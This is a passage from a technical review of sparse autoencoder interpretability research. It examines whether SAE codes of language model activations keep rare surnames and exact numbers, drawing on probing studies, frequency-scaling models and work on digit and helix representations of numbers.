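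Frequency doesn't have a simple effect on features either. Cho and colleagues found that 66.5% of the single-token features in the first layer of GPT-2 small were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, compared with 26.7% of features that responded to several unrelated things. Rarer tokens accounted for 27.8% of the single-token features and 52.9% of the others. Very common tokens were also underrepresented, perhaps because of their strict definition.

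A classifier trained only on "Okafor" can't be tested on a surname it has never seen. One solution is to learn a single matrix $M$ for all words and score word $v$ by

$$\text{score}(v) = u_v^{\top} M f,$$

where $u_v$ is a vector for the word, such as its embedding. The researcher trains $M$ on some surnames and tests it on others. High recall on the new surnames would mean that the code represents names in a consistent way, and not only the names used in training.

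Another baseline should use only the current token, to identify words that a probe could guess from it, such as "euros" from "Lyon". Such a baseline can be strong. Bondielli and colleagues predicted parts of speech from the embeddings, which contain no context, with 88% accuracy, the same as with the full sparse code from layer 30.

The probes also need access to the same positions. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that pooled SAE codes look better when the competing probe uses only the last activation, and that the advantage shrinks when that probe can also combine positions.

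### Randomised models and random features

Some word content survives even in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to compare trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights, some of which kept the original embeddings. Another control replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

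For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and used it to predict where the feature was active. The resulting interpretability scores were often similar for trained and randomised models, especially the largest ones, but were near chance for the control with fresh noise. This suggests that a feature can score well simply because the same token always starts with the same vector.

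Features in the randomised models were still more often specific to one or a few tokens, and they did not become more general in later layers, whereas those in the trained models did. A randomised model would therefore be a useful baseline in a word-recovery test. If "Lyon" is as easy to recover from the randomised model's code as from the trained model's, learning is not needed to explain the result. Random attention heads also mix in earlier words, so the same comparison would show whether training makes "Okafor" easier or harder to recover at "Lyon".

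*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline had fixed random feature directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third, less strict one kept each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the summary scores for these baselines were close to those of fully trained SAEs.

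| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The softer baseline, "soft-frozen", leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting direction can still have cosine 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one, far more than the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Even so, high interpretability scores are weak evidence that the features match anything the model learned, and they don't measure how many words the code keeps.

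Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most frequent features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million, a range roughly like that of word frequencies in a text. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. We would expect this pattern if SAEs kept common words and lost rare names, although the experiment contained no words.

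The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. After 5 million activations, reconstruction and single-feature probing were already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B closely matched features in the reference. After 50 million, 29% did. A feature that identifies "Okafor" in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another, even if the other SAE's code still contains the name. The probe comparison should use several SAEs and probe each one's whole code.

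### The case study with 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) has the broadest comparison of probes on codes and activations. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines, an athlete's sport or a place in Manhattan. The researchers recorded activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

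For the SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, then trained a linear classifier on them. The competing probes used the activations directly, with five methods ranging from a linear classifier to a small neural network. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test AUC.

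With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. There was also no meaningful average improvement when the training data were scarce or unbalanced. SAE probes did not beat ordinary linear probes when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often did worse than ordinary probes.

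In a task that comes close to a bag-of-words test, the probe classifies English sentences by whether they contain "living room". The eight selected SAE features included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects related to scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the most relevant feature, AUC on translated sentences rose by 0.024. The translated sentences don't contain the English words, so this result concerns the idea of a living room more than the wording.

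The study doesn't show how much information the SAEs lost. A code can't contain information that was absent from the activation, and the probes used at most 128 of the code's features, so they may have missed a word that was represented in the others. The SAE probes did better when they used more features and when the SAEs had more active features, while the size of the dictionary mattered little. A limit on active features could therefore be a bigger problem for faint words than a small dictionary.

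### How good scores can hide a missing word

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 113 tasks, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. A missing name, for example, may add little to either squared error or prediction loss, because squared error depends on how much of the activation the name takes up, and prediction loss depends on how often the model uses it to predict the next token.

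Suppose losing "Okafor" raises the loss by 3 nats at the one position in a thousand where the next token depends on the name. The average loss then rises by 0.003 nats. If zeroing the activations would raise the average loss by 8 nats, the SAE still preserves 99.96% of the model's performance on the usual scale. These numbers are invented, but losing any rarely needed word has a similarly small effect. Gu and colleagues found that later layers can also retrieve information from earlier positions again, which makes the effect even smaller.

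SAEs can be designed to discard information that doesn't help prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) measures how closely the error of such an SAE aligns with a direction relevant to predicting the next token. The average alignment was 0.010, below the 0.018 expected by chance, while the reconstruction's alignment with the same direction was 0.042. The model sometimes predicted text slightly better from the reconstructions than from the original activations. A name that isn't needed to predict the next token could disappear from such a reconstruction without raising the loss.

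A model's predictions can also get worse without probes becoming less accurate. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), SAEs trained on whole activations preserved 97% to 99% of the model's performance. When what the paper calls the quiet component was removed from each activation, the figure was 89% to 94%. Yet in Gemma 2 2B, probes on activations without this component were about as accurate as probes on full activations at layer 12, and slightly more accurate at layer 20.

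Researchers therefore need to measure reconstruction and probe accuracy separately. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) does so for Pythia 160M, using eight probing tasks to check that better reconstruction hasn't made the features worse. These tasks don't show whether the sparse code kept a particular name. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls for tests of how reconstruction error changes the text a model generates. To test names this way, researchers could give a model a sentence saying who paid the clinic, replace its activations with reconstructions, and check whether it can repeat the name.

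### Recall by class of word

No published study seems to compare different classes of word by how often a probe recovers particular words from sparse codes. The nearest figures come from Bondielli and colleagues, whose classifier only had to name a word's part of speech, not the word itself. It was correct for 93% of determiners and numerals, 87% of nouns and 83% of proper nouns.

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) measures how well words can be recovered, but without an SAE. Mamba is a language model that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Texts that the researchers rebuilt from this state omitted numbers more often than any other part of speech, and names of organisations more often than other kinds of names. The 50 most frequently omitted tokens included many single letters and common function words.

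By contrast, when Słowikowski and Majewski recovered exact texts from GPT-2 small, they recovered proper nouns and digits better than common function words. But they had an activation for every position, whereas Mamba's state has to hold the whole text at once. Names and numbers may therefore be easy to recover from activations at their own positions but hard to recover from later ones.

To test this for SAEs, researchers would need to run the comparison of four probes on many words from each class, both at the words themselves and at later positions, with the controls above. They would also need to choose how to average the results. Suppose a readout at "Lyon" lists the 20 most likely earlier words. From the sparse code, it recovers "Maria", "paid", "euros", "to", "a", "clinic" and "in", but misses the payer's surname, "Okafor", and the amount, "412". Its recall is still seven out of nine,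 or 78%.

The next table extends the example to 1,000 such texts. All the recall figures are invented. The shares come from the GUM texts that Bondielli and colleagues used, counting only these four classes.

| Class | Share of words | Recall from activation | Recall from code | Recall from current token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 62% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Common nouns | 26% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
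| Names | 9% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Numerals | 3% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average, classes weighted equally | – | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Average, weighted by share | – | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Frequency-weighted recall falls only from 0.88 for the activation to 0.78 for the sparse code, even though the code loses more than half of the names and three quarters of the numerals that were readable from the activation. The average would still be 0.75 if the code lost every name and numeral.

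Smith and colleagues recommend weighting by frequency when scoring the interpretability of features, because many rare, interpretable features can otherwise mask a few uninterpretable ones that are always active. If word recall is weighted the same way, the score can stay high even when rare words are lost, so a test needs to report recall for common and rare words separately.

Guessing inflates the scores too. If $r$ is the recall from the code and $b$ the recall from the current token alone, the share of the remaining words that the code recovers is

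$$\frac{r - b}{1 - b}.$$

In the example, this value is 0.50 for function words, 0.71 for common nouns, 0.24 for names and 0.09 for numerals. Common nouns have the highest value here, although function words had the highest raw recall.

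## Why specific names are hard to recover

Training is more likely to produce features for common words than for rare surnames. Surnames also share their pieces with other names, and general features reconstruct part of each surname. For these reasons, "Okafor" is harder to recover from a sparse code than "clinic", though not impossible.

### Frequency times gain

The value of a feature to the SAE is roughly the frequency of its trigger, $p$, times the error it removes each time, $g$. Suppose a surname occurs once in 10 million tokens and the word "clinic" once in 5,000. Their features are equally valuable if

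$$\frac{g_{\text{surname}}}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{g_{\text{clinic}}}{5{,}000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_{\text{surname}} = 2{,}000\, g_{\text{clinic}}.$$

An activation rarely has that much error to remove. If the "clinic" feature removes error equal to 1% of an activation's squared length, the surname's feature would have to remove 2,000%. Even if the "clinic" feature removes 0.05%, the surname's feature would have to reconstruct a whole activation by itself.

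"Clinic" will therefore get a feature long before the surname does. In a large dictionary, "clinic" already has a feature, so the surname only has to be more useful to represent than the other rare things that still lack one.

The gain also shrinks when other features have already reconstructed part of the surname. If the remaining part has strength $s$ along the new feature's direction, adding the feature under the usual sparsity penalty lowers the loss by $(s - \lambda/2)^2$, as long as $s$ is above $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the gain is 0.81 when $s = 1$. If general surname features reduce $s$ to 0.3, the gain falls to 0.04, and the surname would have to be about 20 times as common to give the same total gain.

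Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, develop this reasoning into a model of how an SAE divides its features among the properties of its data. They write the expected loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of property $i$, $n_i$ is the number of features for it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when it occurs. In the simplest case, a property is either present or absent, and a single feature reduces its loss from 1 to $\lambda$. The best SAE with $N$ features then represents exactly the $N$ most common properties. A surname gets its feature when $N$ reaches its place in the frequency ranking.

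In the model, properties have perpendicular directions and each feature serves only one property. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption breaks these assumptions.

### The completeness study of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested which names had features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. They trained SAEs of three sizes on its middle layer. They then gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features at the last token and had Claude describe each one. A person judged whether any description singled out the name. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists didn't count, but one for such physicists, especially Feynman, narrowly qualified.

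Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had features, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

Templeton and colleagues then measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. The frequency at which a name had a 50% chance of having its own feature was similar in all four categories, and always slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table shows what this implies for each SAE.

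| Features | Dead features | Live features | Even chance at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

A surname that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have a slightly better than even chance of having its own feature in the largest SAE, and a poor chance in the other two. For a name that occurs once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect an SAE to need about a billion live features. It would also need more training data, about a trillion tokens if a name had to appear 1,000 times for the SAE to learn it.

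These thresholds are rough. The frequency counts came from a text search, so the count for the element lead included other uses of the word. Checking only the five most active features could also miss a weaker feature for the name. The test used single words with one common meaning, and most people's names don't fit that description.

A larger dictionary may also add fewer new names than its size suggests. Some properties have a range of values, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering that range with more, narrower features. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling as the number of features grew into the dozens, with each feature covering a shorter arc.

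Suppose frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss for each property falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of properties with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary 100 times as large would represent only about 40 times as many properties. In one simulation, a single very common property took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them represented only 3 million properties.

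Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also varied the distance of their artificial points from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. But Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Some of the additional features therefore described a familiar city in more detail, while two fifths of the London boroughs apparently had no feature.

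### Names with shared parts

A rare surname such as "Okafor" usually spans several tokens, and features for those tokens would also be active in other words. The activation at the last token represents the whole surname only if the model has combined information from its tokens.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how often one activation contains a whole name. They used the model itself, without an SAE, to read out the name. They took the activation at the last token of a name and inserted it into the model in place of an input embedding. A trained vector, the same for every name, then prompted the model to write the name out. In their test set, 87% of the names had two or more tokens.

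The best models, which dated from 2023 and 2024 and had at most 7 billion parameters, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. They reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the result doesn't come from a general ability to recall the last few tokens.

Part of the 65% is guessing, however. In Phi-2, one of the best models, the embedding of the last token was enough to recover 33% of the names, although it contains nothing about the earlier tokens. Some of these names had only one token, and the model could probably guess others from their last piece. The middle layers reached 64%. Correcting for the names that the embedding already gives away, they recovered

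$$\frac{0.64 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 46\%$$

of the remainder.

A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens. One activation in the middle layers was usually enough to reproduce a frequent name, but often not a rarer one. When Phi-2 could copy from the original text, it reproduced 93% of all names. Morand and colleagues conclude that models generally don't store a whole rare name at its last token, since attention can retrieve it from the text. Some rare surnames are therefore already incomplete in the activation the SAE receives.

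Even a complete set of a name's pieces may not be enough to recover the name, because their order may be missing. When Morand and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, Phi-2 recovered 51% of names, but it turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". A sparse code with features for "Ok", "af" and "or" could likewise fail to specify their order.

The same problem arises with first names and surnames. Suppose a text mentions Maria Okafor and Ana Petrov, and the sparse code at a later position contains all four words but not which first name goes with which surname. The names could then be paired in two ways. With five people there would be 120 possible pairings, so a readout could recover every word without identifying any of the people.

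General features narrow down the possible names but don't identify the right one. The code at "Okafor" might contain features for surnames, Nigeria and patients. If 10,000 surnames fit the first two, a feature for the initial letter might reduce them to 1,000. A verbalizer that has to name the patient could pick any of the 1,000, and its description would sound equally plausible.

Well-known places are easier to identify from a combination of features because fewer candidates fit. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, which together would identify New York City. It is much harder to distinguish a patient in Lyon from other patients this way.

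### Recognising a name without identifying it

Features can be very good at showing that a token belongs to a name without showing whose name it is. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that the interpretability company Goodfire built to find personal information in messages to the AI agent of Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. A classifier uses the SAE features from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B to label each token as part of a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

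The best SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, whereas the same model scored 51% when the researchers used an ordinary prompt to ask it for the information. The researchers could train the probes only on synthetic messages. On real messages, the SAE probes outperformed probes trained on the activations, unlike in most of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. The SAE probes had no such advantage in a separate test on English text alone.

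The stricter of the two scoring rules required the classifier to mark exactly the tokens that made up the name. It could do this perfectly without distinguishing "Okafor" from "Petrov". A feature active on both would even help, because it would probably also respond to surnames missing from the training data.

Generalising well and identifying rare names may also require different dictionaries. Goodfire's SAE had 32,768 features, eight times the width of the activation, and Goodfire suspects that a larger one would have generalised less well because its features would have split. An SAE would need to be much larger to have a separate feature for a rare surname.

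Other features distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

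At "Okafor", the second feature might indicate that the model doesn't recognise the name, but it would do the same for thousands of other people. This is partly because Ferrando and colleagues chose the features that worked best across all four kinds of name, which rules out features for individuals. Other features in the same code could still identify the person.

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. The effect was weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the feature also made later attention heads, especially those that retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. If heads that copy names react similarly, the activation at "Lyon" would carry less information about an unfamiliar surname, but the researchers didn't test this.

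The activations themselves often distinguish individual entities. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) checked whether activations at different mentions of the same person, place or organisation lie close together. At the input of Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed, but by layer 8 they had separated. Across the five models tested, linear probes identified the entity with an F1 score of around 0.9.

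These scores may be too optimistic for a surname like "Okafor". Sakata and colleagues excluded entities with fewer than five mentions and reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels. They also gave the model each sentence twice and took the activation from the second mention, so it could include context that follows the name. Even so, the results suggest that activations often contain the identity of a well-documented entity, which an SAE could then preserve.

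### Changing one fact at a time

If a code identifies someone by a combination of attributes, it helps if different features represent different attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can find such features in Llama 2 7B. For example, the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". The researchers replace the values of the continent features at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The model should then complete the prompt with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

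The Cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes as intended. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For the SAE, which had 16,384 features, Huang and colleagues chose the features that a linear classifier used to predict each attribute.

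Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a set of directions by training on the replacements. A multi-task version, MDAS, also trains to keep the other attributes unchanged.

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE's score is even weaker than it looks, because a method that changed nothing would average about 48%. Such a method would have an Iso score of about 95%, since Llama 2 answers about 95% of these questions correctly, and a Cause score of zero. The supervised methods have a large advantage, however, because they train on the same kind of replacement used in the test, while the SAE learns its features without labels.

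Replacing SAE features changed broad attributes of Nobel laureates more reliably than specific ones. For people outside the training data, it changed the laureate's gender as intended in 64% of cases and the field of the prize in 54%, but the birth year and the year of the award in only 0.7% of cases each. The data include seven fields and 145 birth years.

The SAE isn't necessarily the reason so few birth years changed, because no method changed more than 2.3% of them. But principal component analysis, which also learns its directions without labels, changed 23% of the award years, though it left the other attributes intact only 24% of the time. The activation therefore contains some information about the award year that the selected SAE features didn't transfer. Selecting more features might have transferred it, but also changed other attributes.

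A better way of choosing features may not be enough. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether four public SAEs separate a city's country from its continent, using a trained mask to select the features for each attribute. Even with the mask, the SAEs struggled to match the model's own neurons, and all performed far worse than distributed alignment search (DAS). *SAEBench* includes a similar test with a trained mask, so researchers can repeat the comparison on newer SAEs.

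All of these tests use entities the model can answer questions about. They measure whether features separate the facts about an entity, but the name could still be readable even if those facts are mixed together.

### Famous names and combinations of features

Famous names do have their own features. In their SAE with 4 million features, Templeton and colleagues found features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features also respond to descriptions of the person and to the historical context. The Earhart feature could therefore identify her in a text about her last flight that never names her, but a readout that listed "Earhart" among the text's words would be wrong.

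Other features can also identify a name that has no feature of its own. At "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the largest SAE was one for that bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases with "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks. Even without the first feature, the other four would leave little doubt about which bridge the text refers to.

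The evidence for a rare surname such as "Okafor" could be spread over many features that are also active on similar names, but at slightly different strengths. Suppose two surnames activate the same features, and the average strength of each feature differs between them by 0.3. If the strength also varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5, guessing the surname from one feature would be wrong 38% of the time. Combining 25 features that vary independently increases the separation between the surnames from 0.6 to 3 standard deviations and reduces the error to about 7%.

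With 1,000 candidate surnames that differ by similar amounts, those 25 features would usually identify the wrong one, but 225 would almost always identify the right one. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 active features per token, so combining 225 is possible. But real features often vary together, and a probe would need many examples of each surname to learn such small differences.

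## Why numbers are hard to recover

An SAE could identify any number below 1,000 with only 30 features, ten for each digit position. Each feature would be active on about a tenth of these numbers, so the frequency-times-gain calculation would be far more favourable than for a rare surname. Surnames can't be identified with so few shared features. But numbers are still hard to recover because every digit must be right, and because models seem to store numbers partly as positions on curves, which SAE features represent awkwardly.

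### How tokenizers cut numbers

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, early Llama models and Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compares "99" with "100". Llama 3 uses one token for each number, while Gemma and Qwen use two tokens for "99" and three for "100". The Mistral and Phi tokenizers in the comparison add a separate token for the preceding space, so they use three tokens for "99" and four for "100".

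When a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the embedding at the "2" of "412" contains no information about the "4" or the "1". Attention has to move that information from the earlier tokens, as it does for a surname split into pieces. If "412" is a single token, its embedding alone identifies the number.

Both kinds of model split longer numbers. *IGC* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 8B divides them from the left into groups of three digits, so "4120" becomes "412" and "0", and "41200" becomes "412" and "00". The token "412" can therefore be the whole of 412 or the start of 4,120 or 41,200. At that token the model hasn't processed any later digits, so the activation can hold the three digits but not the value of the whole number. All the digits are first available at the number's last token.

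Tokenization also affects how much of a number the model must compute at once. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with three-digit tokens must compute a whole three-digit answer before writing any of it, whereas Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, only needs to compute the next digit. Models with single-digit tokens might therefore be less likely to collect a complete number in one activation.

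### Approximate size

The simplest proposal is that activations record a number's size along a single direction. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on addition problems and could read the input numbers from the activations. They could also change the model's answer by adding a vector to the activations.

However, the estimates are too rough to give an exact number. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation at its last token. On questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", probes on the best layer of Mistral 7B had a median relative error of 2.3%. If the number were 412, half the estimates would fall outside the range from about 403 to 421. On scientific papers the median error was 19%, which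 widens the range to about 333 to 491.

Even the 2.3% figure makes the probes look better than they are. Yuchi and colleagues found that the probes had overfitted to the format of the questions, and a probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation. The researchers suggest that numbers in real papers play many different roles, which the model may represent along different directions.

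They also used the probe's estimates to compare the two numbers in each question. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, the comparison was no better than guessing. Such a probe could show that Okafor paid a few hundred euros, but not that she paid 412.

### Separate digits

When models get arithmetic wrong, their answers are often far off in value but differ from the correct answer in only one digit. If the correct sum is 833, for example, Llama 3 8B is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that about 80% of the model's wrong answers to sums of four to eight numbers had only one wrong digit. Levy and Geva took this as a sign that the model stores digits separately.

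To test the idea, they placed the ten digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and trained one linear probe per digit position to predict the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right),$$

where $x$ is the digit. They gave the model each number up to 2,000 on its own, took the activation at the last token, and trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200. From layer 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they instead placed all 2,000 numbers on one circle, the probe was right less than 1% of the time.

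Mistral uses one token per digit, so the activation at a number's last digit must also contain the earlier digits. Single-digit tokenization therefore doesn't prevent a model from combining the digits of a short number in one activation.

Accuracy per digit can make recovery look better than it is. If a readout recovers each of three digits independently with probability 0.9, the whole number is right with probability

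$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

or 73% of the time. For nine digits this falls to 39%. Conversely, getting 91% of three-digit numbers completely right requires about 97% accuracy on each digit. The size of the error also depends on which digit is wrong, since one wrong digit can turn 412 into 413 or 912.

To test whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva reversed the activation along a digit's two probe directions and asked the model to add zero to the number. The reversal should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. A similar change along a linear size direction succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The model seems to use the digit circles, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that, given the low success rate, it may also hold other copies of the number.

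### Circles of several sizes

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had already used SAEs to find circular arrangements of other ordered words, namely weekdays and months, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles when they add days or months.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined several circles with a line. In their model, the activation for a number $n$ from 0 to 99 is approximately

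$$h(n) \approx c_0\, n + \sum_{T} \left( c_T \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} + s_T \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $c_0$, $c_T$ and $s_T$ are fixed vectors. The period $T$ is the number of steps after which a circle repeats. A single circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. They found it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

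To test whether the helix holds the information the model uses, researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong number and replaced the activation at that number. The replacement was either the real activation for the right number or an approximation to it. The table shows how much each replacement raised the score of the right answer at the best layer.

| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
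|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $n - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $n \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - n = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does very well on addition and subtraction. The last task is closer to recovery, because the model only has to repeat $n$. On that task, the helix has only about two thirds of the effect of the real activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that activations may hold structure that the helix leaves out.

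A small error on the largest circle is enough to change the number. With a period of 100, neighbouring values lie 3.6 degrees apart. On a circle of radius $R$, the squared distance between them is

$$(2R\sin 1.8^\circ)^2 \approx 0.004\,R^2.$$

An error of about 0.4% of the squared radius therefore turns 12 into 13, and an error of just over 0.1% towards 13 is enough to make 13 the nearest value. If the circle accounts for 1% of the variance of the activations, the full step from 12 to 13 adds about 0.00004 to the normalised error of an SAE, which is too little to notice in a reconstruction score.

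The circle with period 10 is much more robust because its neighboring values lie 36 degrees apart, which makes the squared distance between them 38% of the squared radius. Combining the two circles can also correct errors. If the large circle gives roughly 15 and the small one gives a last digit of 2, the number is probably 12. Losing the small circle would leave only an approximate value, while losing the large one would leave only the last digit. Neither circle can supply the hundreds digit, because 12, 112 and 412 fall on the same point of both.

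### Probes that use many periods

A probe that combines sine and cosine waves of many periods can identify the whole number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, applied such a probe to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. In most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, it identified almost every number, including numbers left out of its training, and did better than probes for size alone. In Llama 3 1B, it misidentified only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The exception to this accuracy was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern although the model is good at arithmetic.

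Each of these numbers has its own token, so a lookup table could identify them all from their embeddings. A probe can also identify "412" without having seen it in training, because the embeddings follow a regular pattern. A probe for surnames has no comparable pattern to use.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on activations from ordinary text, including medical texts and recipes, rather than on embeddings. The test numbers were again ones the probes had not seen. Accuracy was above 80% in almost all cases and above 90% in most, with the weak results mainly in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on the sums did not work on ordinary text. These results cover exact recovery at the number's own position, and they suggest that Levy and Geva's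 single large circle failed because of a limitation in the probe.

Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence that a number can be recovered. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. Among several small models trained on the same data, an LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM. The probe scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

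They explain the difference by writing each number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, and giving it the embedding

$$e(n) = A r + B m.$$

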